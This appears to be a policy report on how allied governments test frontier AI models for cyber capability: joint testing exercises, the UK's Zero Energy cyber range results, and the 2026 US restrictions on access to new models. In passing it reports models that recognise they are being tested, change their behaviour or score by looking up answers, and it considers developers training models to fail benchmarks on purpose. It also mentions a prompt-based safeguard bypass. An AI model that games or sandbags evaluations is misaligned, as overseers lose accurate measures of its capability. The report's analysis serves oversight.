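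The pilot and the joint US–UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 took place within the same few weeks of late 2024. They showed that the two governments could work on a model together, but the models are long out of date and much of the politics has changed. The United States is not listed as a participant in the third exercise.

That exercise is the most useful one here because it dealt with agents, and a model on a cyber range is an agent. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cybersecurity part, which UK AISI led. Testers from UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 professional-level tasks). They started from a common set-up with ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the same tools and the same temperature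 (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Each team then changed one setting at a time to find out how much it mattered.

The choice of tasks mattered most. In one set of baseline runs, the stronger model succeeded in about 68 percent of attempts on Intercode and 11 percent on Cybench. Both are respectable public tests, so two agencies could reach opposite verdicts just because one chose Intercode and the other chose Cybench. Changing the prompts or removing a tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. Temperature affected only one of the two models, whose average score on Intercode fell by 39 percent between the lowest setting and the highest.

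Doubling the token limit barely helped either. Neither model gained much beyond a million tokens, and the stronger one often used up its tokens repeating plans that had already failed. But when UK AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on The Last Ones in 2026, the model was still making progress as it approached the limit. In December, on a harder range, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million. An agency that kept the old limit of 2.5 million would have stopped that run about 3 percent of the way through and recorded a failure. If allies set a common limit, they'll have to revise it as models get better at using more tokens.

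The exercise also revealed faults in the tests. The instructions for one task referred to a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was called encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed for that reason. A keyword search found signs of similar problems, such as missing files and broken connections, in 40 percent of one model's failed cases and 13 percent of the other's. If every institute had used the same faulty copy, they might all have agreed on a score that was too low.

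Agencies could also disagree because they score results differently. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. An agency would count all 45 as solved if it required only one success per task, but none if it required every attempt to succeed. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider the first rule, which suits situations where an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

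This exercise couldn't show how much allied governments' verdicts would differ if each tested a model in its own way, because the testers had agreed on a set-up beforehand. The part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information was even more centralised. Singapore ran the main tests, France and South Korea ran some variations, and the others mostly translated tasks and judged the answers. Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya's institute, for example, wrote tasks on fraud and helped to analyse the cyber results, but there is no record of it running a model, which a government would need to do to check the verdict it contributed to.

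Graders may disagree even when they read the same transcript. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, a report on a later joint test with South Korea, notes that automated and human graders can differ because they understand the task and its context differently. This is less of a problem in cybersecurity, where the model either produces the hidden text or doesn't, but the problem returns when testers give credit for partial progress or ask whether an attack would have set off an alarm.

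### Safeguards and versions

The joint exercise used open models, so the testers avoided a problem that arises with unreleased commercial ones. A developer can supply a commercial model with its safeguards on or off, and that choice may reverse how two models rank. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports the company's own tests, in which people or programs try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. An institute that tested the public versions might therefore get less hacking out of the newer model. But UK AISI tested with safeguards off and found the newer model far more capable than the older one.

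Testing with safeguards on gives an idea of what a customer could do with the product, while testing with them off gives an idea of what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or a customer with a new jailbreak. Both results would be useful, but a government's report of "low risk" or "high risk" is ambiguous unless it states which was measured.

Two institutes may not have the same model. Developers often keep adjusting a model until release, so the copy Washington receives in March may differ from the one London receives in April. Released models vary too. The Network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), warns that companies hosting the same model may serve it with materially different abilities, for instance because they compress it. It advises testers to record the host as well as the version. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model's output fully repeatable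 either, because the way a host batches requests can change it.

Some models also seem to recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, or score without doing the task, for example by looking up the answer online. One institute may notice this in the transcripts while another sees only the score.

### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 UK AISI published a lopsided result that is unlikely to be due to luck. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range, Zero Energy, as a simulation of a fictional company's network. The company does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built the range with the American firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it had no planted route to the goal. The model started without a login and had to recover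 the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse to gain control of the research network.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

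Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above roughly 74 percent, based on the same kind of interval that was so wide for Mythos Preview. Even at 74 percent, two agencies that each ran the model ten times on this range, using the same method and the at-least-half rule, would disagree only about 5 percent of the time.

A second agency could afford to repeat the test, since 40 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 would come to roughly $6,700. Time is a bigger constraint. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so 40 consecutive runs would take 71 days, and the agency would need several copies of the range to run the tests in parallel. It would also need either to get the range from UK AISI or to spend five months building something like it.

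The 12 successes are harder to interpret, because someone who wanted to play down the result could cite any of four test conditions. UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running on the simulated machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The testers had turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines.

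A reviewer who wanted to emphasize the models' abilities could also find support in the results. UK AISI considers its results a minimum because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved them, and because the models did original security research of a kind the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but cautioned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. OpenAI places both Astra models at its "critical" level of cyber capability, and the behaviour in the test supports that rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report. But OpenAI's definition refers to attacks on well-protected targets, and two governments could accept every number in the British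 report and still disagree about whether a network with modern defences and no one on duty is well protected.

NIST lists this kind of problem among the open questions of AI measurement. Testers often claim to have measured a broad skill when they have measured success at a particular task. For example, they might test whether a model can recover a password hash from a small simulated network, then claim that it can attack companies. Most real companies use cloud services, have employees and run old software, all of which Zero Energy lacks. Some of these differences would make an attack harder and others easier.

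Another tester's results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the headline can depend on the choice of test. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular used challenges based on real software and hardware. The model solved 63 percent of the "Easy" ones, 30 percent of the "Medium" and 39 percent of the "Hard", but none of the "Elite". Irregular's headline result is therefore that the model failed the hardest challenges, whereas UK AISI's is that it beat the hardest range every time it finished a run. Irregular's difficulty labels aren't very reliable either, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the "Hard" challenges than on the "Easy" ones.

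The two testers do agree that GPT-6 Astra is much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. Allies that use different tests can probably agree on how models rank more easily than on where to draw the line between safe and dangerous. A ranking is enough for many purposes. For example, if an ally knows that a new model is far ahead of anything its hospitals have faced, it can start warning them before there is an agreed definition of "critical".

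Zero Energy also shows how quickly a test can become outdated. UK AISI took five months to build it, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. Once every new model can solve a range, the range no longer helps distinguish between them. If ten governments had to negotiate a common range, it might well stop being useful before they finished. They would do better to agree on how to build, run and report tests, and let the tests themselves change.

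### What the Network has agreed

The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and announced eight areas of consensus in February 2026, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and describe their methods so that others can, in principle, repeat it. Evaluators should choose whether to measure a model's best or typical performance according to the test's purpose, check transcripts for errors, and state the uncertainty of their results. They should also report each evaluation separately, make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, and consider how models behave in different languages and cultures.

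An institute that did all this would make its differences from other institutes easy to find. In the 40-and-60-percent example, each agency would learn that the other had used different tools. It could then try those tools itself, though the consensus would not require it to.

Members left five questions open, several of which bear directly on verdicts. They had not settled whether a test needs a theory of how the skill it measures would lead to harm, what evaluators should do first when money is short, or what they should keep confidential. They also disagreed about how flexible a common report template should be, and had not settled how to test whole systems rather than models alone.

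The American account of the same agreement is more reserved. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary", notes that the consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, and says that CAISI will continue to advocate for American interests in the Network. This advocacy need not make the methods worse, since a tester in Tokyo can use a sound American method whatever Washington's reason for promoting it.

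The guidance of July 2026 turns the consensus into practical advice, and it shows clear American influence because it builds on a NIST draft. It separates the scoring of answers from the way testers obtain them. Scoring should always follow the same criteria. Prompts and settings may vary between models if the aim is to find the most each can do, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. This is sensible, but it means that two institutes can both follow the guidance and still obtain answers in quite different ways.

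A tester who tries many prompts on the same tasks and reports the best score will exaggerate what the model can do. To reduce this risk, the NAAIMES guidance suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks to adjust prompts and settings and keeping the rest unseen for the final test. This works for a set of several hundred questions, but an institute with a single expensive cyber range has nothing to hold back for the final test.

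The document covers automated tests in which a model answers questions and a program, often another model, marks the answers. It excludes tests of agents, including those on cyber ranges, although many of the same practices apply to them. It also excludes tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. The allies' most detailed common method therefore does not cover the kind of test that produced the alarming results of 2026, or how to reach a verdict from a score.

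UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises members' published answers to some of the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold cyber datasets and jailbreak details. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. This advice would also help allies, because two agencies that know their tests inform different decisions can stop expecting the same verdict.

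### What Inspect settles

Inspect, the British testing software that several institutes share, connects a model to a task, lets it use tools, handles errors and logs everything it does. Testers used it for the cyber part of the third joint exercise, with a version of Cybench that CAISI wrote, even though the United States didn't take part. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, companies and non-profits.

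With Inspect, an institute in Seoul can run a test from London using the same code, instead of rebuilding it from a description and accidentally introducing small differences. If the British institute shares its logs, the Seoul institute can also see where a model got stuck. This saves labour, which matters a great deal to a small institute.

Inspect's users still choose the tasks, prompts, token budget and number of runs, and the tool has no threshold for danger. Two agencies could therefore use identical copies and have the same disagreement as in the example above.

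Sharing code and tests can also spread mistakes. If a second agency had run Zero Energy from a copy of the British files, it would have copied the router mistake too, and its agreement with UK AISI would have looked like confirmation. An agency with its own range might have got a different result and investigated why. Allies probably need a few shared tests to check that their testers work to the same standard, and some separate ones to catch each other's errors.

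### Whether a shared method is a norm

The Network's agreement looks partly like a norm. It expects third-party evaluators, who test models for businesses and governments, to follow fairly definite practices: record the settings, keep the logs and report the uncertainty. Australia published the guidance nationally in the same month, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). But the guidance doesn't require any government to test a model, share a result with an ally or act on one.

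Some evidence suggests that testers follow such expectations even when it is to their disadvantage. UK AISI disclosed that it had misconfigured the router in a range it had spent five months building, although keeping quiet would have made for a cleaner headline. But scientists are expected to admit such errors anyway, so the institute might have done the same without any agreement. In that case, it would have been following a professional norm rather than one specific to an alliance.

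The wish for comparable results extends beyond allies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference written mostly by researchers at Chinese institutions, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable and reviewable evidence. It also finds that most of the 24 countries assessed were weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions.

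The American classified benchmark is the obvious test of the Network's principle that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, because no outsider can repeat a secret test. But members left open what evaluators should share, so the United States can keep its benchmark secret without breaking anything it agreed to in February. An ally could object to the secrecy but would have no common rule to cite against it.

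The Network plans to work on agent tests next. Guidance on those would cover cyber ranges, and members would have to decide how much to disclose about budgets, tools and safeguards in the tests that matter most to their security services.

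## Who sees a new model first, and who can be cut off?

Agreed test methods are little help to an institute that cannot get the model, and in 2026 allied governments learned how easily they could be denied access. Anthropic kept its most capable model from most of the world in April. The US government barred all foreigners from that model's successors in June, and in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models even from Britain's testers.

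### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software and infrastructure many others depend on, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Members included large technology companies, cloud providers and financial institutions.

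Defenders outside the programme, many of them outside the United States, had no such head start. In May The Next Web reported that the EU was demanding access to Mythos for its cyber defence. Euro-area finance ministers had discussed the model as a risk to financial stability because it could find flaws in the systems banks run on. According to the same report, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit more organisations, so American reluctance to share the model began well before any formal restriction.

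Britain was better placed to test new models. A minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable (a later version for the public) before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU has legal powers over models that Britain lacks, but those powers may have made it harder for the EU to get access. RUSI points out that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also their regulator. But UK AISI's access was for testing, so it did not help a British hospital that wanted to scan its own systems.

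In early June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU also negotiated access to the next version, Mythos 5, for its cyber agency, ENISA. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so ENISA could have used it for at most three days before the US government intervened.

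### The June directive

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 publicly with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It applied by nationality, not location, so a French engineer in California lost access, while an American in Paris could in principle have kept it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

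Most of this comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter made no exception for allies, so it put UK AISI staff, who had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, in the same position as a Chinese intelligence officer.

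The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit.

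More than 100 security experts made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the ban. One of them, Alex Stamos, told Axios that Fable could not find all the security bugs in the whole Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the experts also pointed out in the letter that people could get the same help from other American models and from Chinese ones.

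Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding that its product was no worse than the others. Still, anyone with access to the Amazon report could repeat Anthropic's comparison, and the government has not published its own analysis. Even if Anthropic is right, officials who had just learned of a bypass on a Friday could not have known how serious it was, which might justify a pause of a few days. That uncertainty does not explain why the order singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same prompts.

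### Which restrictions outlasted June

The government allowed a set of American organisations to resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is awkward because the government's own executive order, signed that month, disclaims any licensing requirement.

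Accounts differ on which models foreign users regained. Fortune (2026) correctly reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. A 1 July update on Anthropic's page describes access to both models as restored. But according to the text below it, only the approved American organisations had access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to expand access to other American and international Glasswing partners. The legal ban on both models had therefore ended, but foreign defenders were still waiting for Mythos 5, the more useful of the two. Anthropic's announcement gave no date for restoring their access.

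Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Customers in the United Arab Emirates, for example, could buy Fable 5.1, according to tbreak, but only a set of American organisations could have Mythos 5.1. This release plan, coordinated with the US government, had much the same effect as the export-control order Washington had needed in June to keep foreigners away from the less restricted model.

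Anthropic had also promised American officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. The announcement included no matching promise to allied governments, although Anthropic hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination.

### The September request and the October reversal

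UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, as the Financial Times first reported on 9 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Some British officials suspected, but could not confirm, that Washington had asked for the model to be withheld, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of the FT story by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika.

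A likely explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An unnamed senior American official defended the request to Politico, but the White House did not answer either outlet on the record. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

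How the companies responded is less certain. Anthropic appears to have complied, but the reports do not date the request, and it may have come after Anthropic had decided to keep Mythos 5.1 in the United States. OpenAI's response is even less clear. On 22 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover these releases, but neither company confirmed that it had kept any of them from the institute.

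UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, before its release at the start of September. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, cited that test in a letter to a parliamentary committee, where he also acknowledged the lack of access to Mythos 5.1, according to Mint. The Astra test can be consistent with the senior official's claim that American review first had been "our policy with every new frontier model", because American agencies could have examined Astra first and still left UK AISI enough time before the release. If so, the policy was about the order of testing, and Britain lost access only when a developer released a model before Britain's turn to test it.

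On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the newspaper's explanation that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Reuters could not immediately get a comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The claim of a reversal therefore rests on one newspaper's reporting. UK AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra make it more believable, because the institute ran that model with its safeguards off, which would normally require the developer's help.

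News of the reversal came only 17 days after news of the request, but the interruption was longer for the model that mattered, Mythos 5.1, which had been out for 40 days by 11 October. It is also unclear from the reports of the reversal whether American agencies still see new models first.

### The American case for going first

The senior official told Politico that the reason for the request was "Because they're American companies". This argument has some merit. Washington has authority over the developers, and American voters will blame it if one of their models does serious damage. It would also be odd for the US government to learn from a foreign institute what an American company had built. Trump has gone further and objected to "globalist" organisations interfering in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели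 для проверки* (2026).

UK AISI is a poor example of such interference because it belongs to one allied government and cannot delay a launch. Responsibility for a company is a stronger reason to see its model early than to keep others away from it.

The official also argued that the United States should secure its own systems before partners get the model. Each new group with access to a model that is very good at finding flaws adds some risk that the group will misuse it or let it escape, and that risk matters less once defenders have fixed the flaws. A government will naturally want its own hospitals and power stations protected first.

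This works better for networks than for software. American agencies can strengthen a particular American network without telling anyone. But if the model finds a flaw in a widely used operating system, the maker has to publish a fix, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Allies who had no warning must then rush to install the fix while criminals try to exploit unpatched machines. American networks also run foreign software, such as the Latvian router system in which the Polish response team found flaws. Washington needs foreign maintainers to repair that software, and they can start sooner if they or their governments have advance warning.

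The best argument for limiting early access to a few testers is the risk of a leak. Testers often want a model with its safeguards off, which is the version a thief would most want. More testers also mean more accounts, more people who know what the model can do, and more test networks that an agent might escape from. David Wroe, who works on AI security at the Australian group Good Ancestors, wants Australia to be among the first to get access, but he says he understands why American companies and officials are careful about who gets it.

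How much an extra institute adds to this risk depends on how its access is arranged. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, so that testers never hold a copy, and can log everything they do. None of the accounts of the June and September decisions attributes a leak to UK AISI, and the bypass that set off the June ban came from researchers at an American company. Supporters of the American policy could fairly reply that a clean record offers little reassurance when a single theft would be irreversible. That is a reason to vet every tester, but a nationality rule is a crude way to do it.

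### The allied case for earlier access

Allies argue that a delay hurts defenders more than attackers, who can keep using the tools they already have. OpenAI supports the premise in its open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, where it says it expects AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". OpenAI sells defensive tools and so has a commercial interest in this forecast, but the Five Eyes governments have given a similar timetable.

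The argument depends on how unusual the withheld model is. If attackers have nothing like it, a few weeks' delay does allies little harm, because nobody can yet attack them with such a tool. If attackers already have something similar, allied defenders need the model at once, and withholding it protects almost nothing. The open letter about Fable 5 is persuasive because attackers seem to have already had tools similar to Fable with its safeguards on. Mythos 5 was more unusual. Anthropic claims that it finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. That advantage shrinks as rivals catch up. If a comparable model is likely to reach criminals in six months, an ally that waits two months for access loses a third of its time to prepare.

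Allied testers can also find problems that American testers miss. The US government seemed to agree in 2024, when NIST said the US institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety "in close collaboration with" its British partner. By leaving out UK AISI, which has far more money than CAISI, Washington gives up free help from skilled testers.

Fable 5 offers some evidence that new testers can find flaws earlier ones missed. The US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden skills. Amazon's researchers reported their narrower bypass within days of the launch. This is weak evidence for adding another government, because the researchers worked for a company and Anthropic considers the finding minor.

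Whether Britain loses anything by testing second depends on how much time is left before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 February and plans to release it on 1 March. If American agencies take three weeks, which is within the 30 days the executive order allows them, UK AISI has one week. At the pace of GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, UK AISI could complete only three runs on a single copy of the range in that week. The developer could postpone the launch, but it will not want to if it is racing competitors.

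In the longer term, allies who fear losing access may build or buy alternatives. The German Marshall Fund calls June a hard lesson because Washington showed that it could cut off frontier AI at will. Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls cannot restrict them. An ally that downloads an open-weight Chinese model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing does. RUSI reports that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and that British industrial firms including BAE Systems plan a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

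This threat is not very strong yet. The German Marshall Fund itself thinks full technological sovereignty is neither achievable nor practical, and expects Europe to keep American systems for commercial uses while moving national security data to European ones. It cites French and German decisions to replace the American data-analysis company Palantir, but those decisions concern a different product and may have had other causes. No ally can build a model equal to Mythos 5 in time for the next release. A defence ministry would also be reluctant to give its network plans to a Chinese model, although running the model on isolated machines would remove part of the worry.

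The warning is more convincing over several years. Once a government has paid for its own models and trained its staff on them, it will need American access less, and Washington will have less to offer in return for cooperation. Britain seems to have taken the danger seriously. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

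Some American politicians accept the allies' argument. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, said after the November midterm elections that Australia should have priority access to the most capable American models and that Washington was wrong to withhold Mythos from its Five Eyes partners. She wants a unified "Western stack" of software. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, which reports her remarks, seems to conflate the April release of Mythos Preview with the June ban. It says the government partly lifted the ban after "a couple of months", but Anthropic's dates put it at 18 days. Her proposal would help Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but not ENISA, Japan or South Korea unless Congress included them.

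### A favour or an expectation?

If allied governments shared a norm of early access, they should have appealed to it when they lost that access. The clearest appeal to a rule came from the European Commission, which warned in June that security was a common problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's summary. This goes beyond a complaint about the harm to European banks, because it addresses how allies ought to treat each other. But the Commission did not cite any American promise in that summary. European leaders did not discuss the directive when they met Trump and the heads of the AI companies at the G7 summit that month, according to RUSI.

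Britain's public language in September was milder. A government spokesperson said that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that Britain would go on working with the United States. The spokesperson appealed to common interest and accused nobody of breaking a commitment. In private, officials worried that UK AISI might stop getting the newest models altogether. They had evidently come to count on access, but they could have done so even if they saw it as a favour. Narayan's lobbying also fits the view that access was a favour, though outsiders don't know what he said, and he may have reminded the Americans of past understandings.

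Washington had defended its land mines in South Korea at length, but in September 2026 an unnamed official offered only a sentence about American companies and said it was existing policy for the United States to review models first. The administration neither apologised nor claimed an exception, which suggests that it did not think it owed Britain access.

No one had yet shared a model unwillingly, either. UK AISI's earlier access came from developers who got free expert testing in return, and the arrangement broke down the first time the White House objected. October's reversal might be the first case, if Washington gave up an advantage to keep an ally happy. It could equally have wanted the British results.

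On this evidence, early access was a favour, although it was granted fairly regularly. The Commission's complaint and Trahan's criticism are the beginnings of an expectation that a government restricting a model should not treat its allies like its adversaries. That expectation falls short of a right to test, and the White House had not publicly accepted it as of the October reversal.

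## What else keeps governments from sharing tests and results?

Even if Washington promised never again to cut off an ally, allied governments would have other reasons not to share their tests and results. Intelligence agencies have a use for some of the findings. Developers are wary of testers who can fine them, and most institutes have little to offer in exchange. Sharing also stays useful for only a limited time, because some models come from developers outside every allied scheme.

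### Secret tests and offensive use

The NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered in the United States, protects American government networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If one of its tests shows that a new model can take over a common type of router, the agency learns that American routers of that type need fixing and that foreign ones are open to attack. It can't easily get the American routers fixed and still break into the foreign ones, because once the manufacturer publishes a fix, the agency's targets can install it too. Telling an ally carries the same risk, since the ally will want to warn its own hospitals.

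This conflict is likely to come up in the clearinghouse that the June executive order directed the Treasury to form in consultation with the NSA and other agencies. Its job is to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the fixes, and AI companies and infrastructure operators can take part voluntarily. The order doesn't specify whether the NSA may keep a flaw out of the clearinghouse (governments have separate procedures for such decisions), and it names no foreign partner.

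Developers could also cheat on a published test, so that its scores would no longer measure what a model can do. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. A developer that wanted to keep a model out of the American review could similarly train it to fail the benchmark's tasks while leaving most of its hacking skill intact. Another developer might want the designation because, as RUSI points out, giving the government early access can help a company win contracts and fend off rivals. It might train its model on the tasks to raise the score.

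These are good reasons to keep some things secret, but allies can't write an American threshold into their own rules, or check that officials apply it evenly, if they don't know what it is. If the US told Japan that a certain model was not covered, Japanese officials would not know whether the model was bad at hacking, the benchmark was narrow, or the developer had never asked for an assessment.

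*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments that suggest uncertainty about a threshold can also discourage cooperation. Players in these games contribute to a common effort to avert a disaster. When nobody is sure where the point of disaster lies, they expect less of one another and so contribute less themselves, and cooperation collapses. The comparison with the American threshold is loose, because the US government knows where that threshold lies, whereas the games hide the danger point from everyone. The government may also prefer to keep its allies unsure. Mengesha observes that companies resist spelling out their triggers for action because ambiguity gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and the same could be true of a government dealing with its allies.

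Much of the American secrecy has little to do with classification. The executive order classifies the benchmark and threshold, but not the framework for how companies and agencies work together, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The leaked parts of the framework are fairly mundane. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it provides for high-security storage during the review, limits on which employees can use the model, and detailed logs of who uses it. An attacker would gain very little from reading these rules, and an ally could copy them the same week. Sources also told Axios that a covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either phrase.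 An ally that read the document might therefore still not know which models it covers.

A Semafor columnist defends the secrecy, arguing that the framework is really meant to give the US government a head start in cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. But he concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and he suspects the government has little to hide yet because the science is so immature. If he is right, allies who assume the US has a superior method may be overestimating what they are missing.

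More than 25 American organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may have to withhold parts of it but ask for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Their concerns are domestic, such as public trust and the disadvantage to small developers who have not seen the rules. Publishing these details would also give allies most of what they need to design a compatible review.

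UK AISI already publishes a good deal about its tests without apparent harm. It has disclosed that one set of its cyber tasks has 70 items, 8 of them at expert level, and that each model gets five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It has also published how many steps and machines The Last Ones has and how far each model got. None of this would help anyone break into a company. But testers should share the files and solutions for each task only with other testers, because a developer could train a model on them. Details of an unrepaired flaw should go to whoever can repair it.

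It is less clear whether governments should publish the threshold, but doing so is probably safer than it sounds. Suppose a government announced that it would treat a model as dangerous if it completed an undisclosed cyber range of a stated difficulty in half of 40 runs. A developer that knew this rule but had never seen the range could stay under the threshold by making its model worse at hacking, which would be acceptable to the government. The developer could also teach the model to recognise tests and fail on purpose, but it could try that even if the threshold were secret. The main drawback is that the public would know roughly how capable a model below the threshold might be.

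Governments can also share secrets with a few allies. The Five Eyes have long exchanged classified material, so the United States could show the benchmark to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand without publishing it. That would leave out the EU, Japan and South Korea, and a threshold that only five governments know could hardly serve as a rule for the rest.

### Testers who can fine the company

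A developer gets free advice when UK AISI finds a weakness in its model. If the EU's AI Office finds the weakness, the developer gets the same advice but may also face a fine or an order to withdraw the product. A cautious company will therefore want to show more to UK AISI, so the AI Office may know less about a model despite having more power over it.

Events in the spring of 2026 seem to fit this. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, recounts that UK AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and that the British government wrote to business leaders about the risks two days later. When Politico asked eight national cyber agencies in Europe about the model, only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude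 Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

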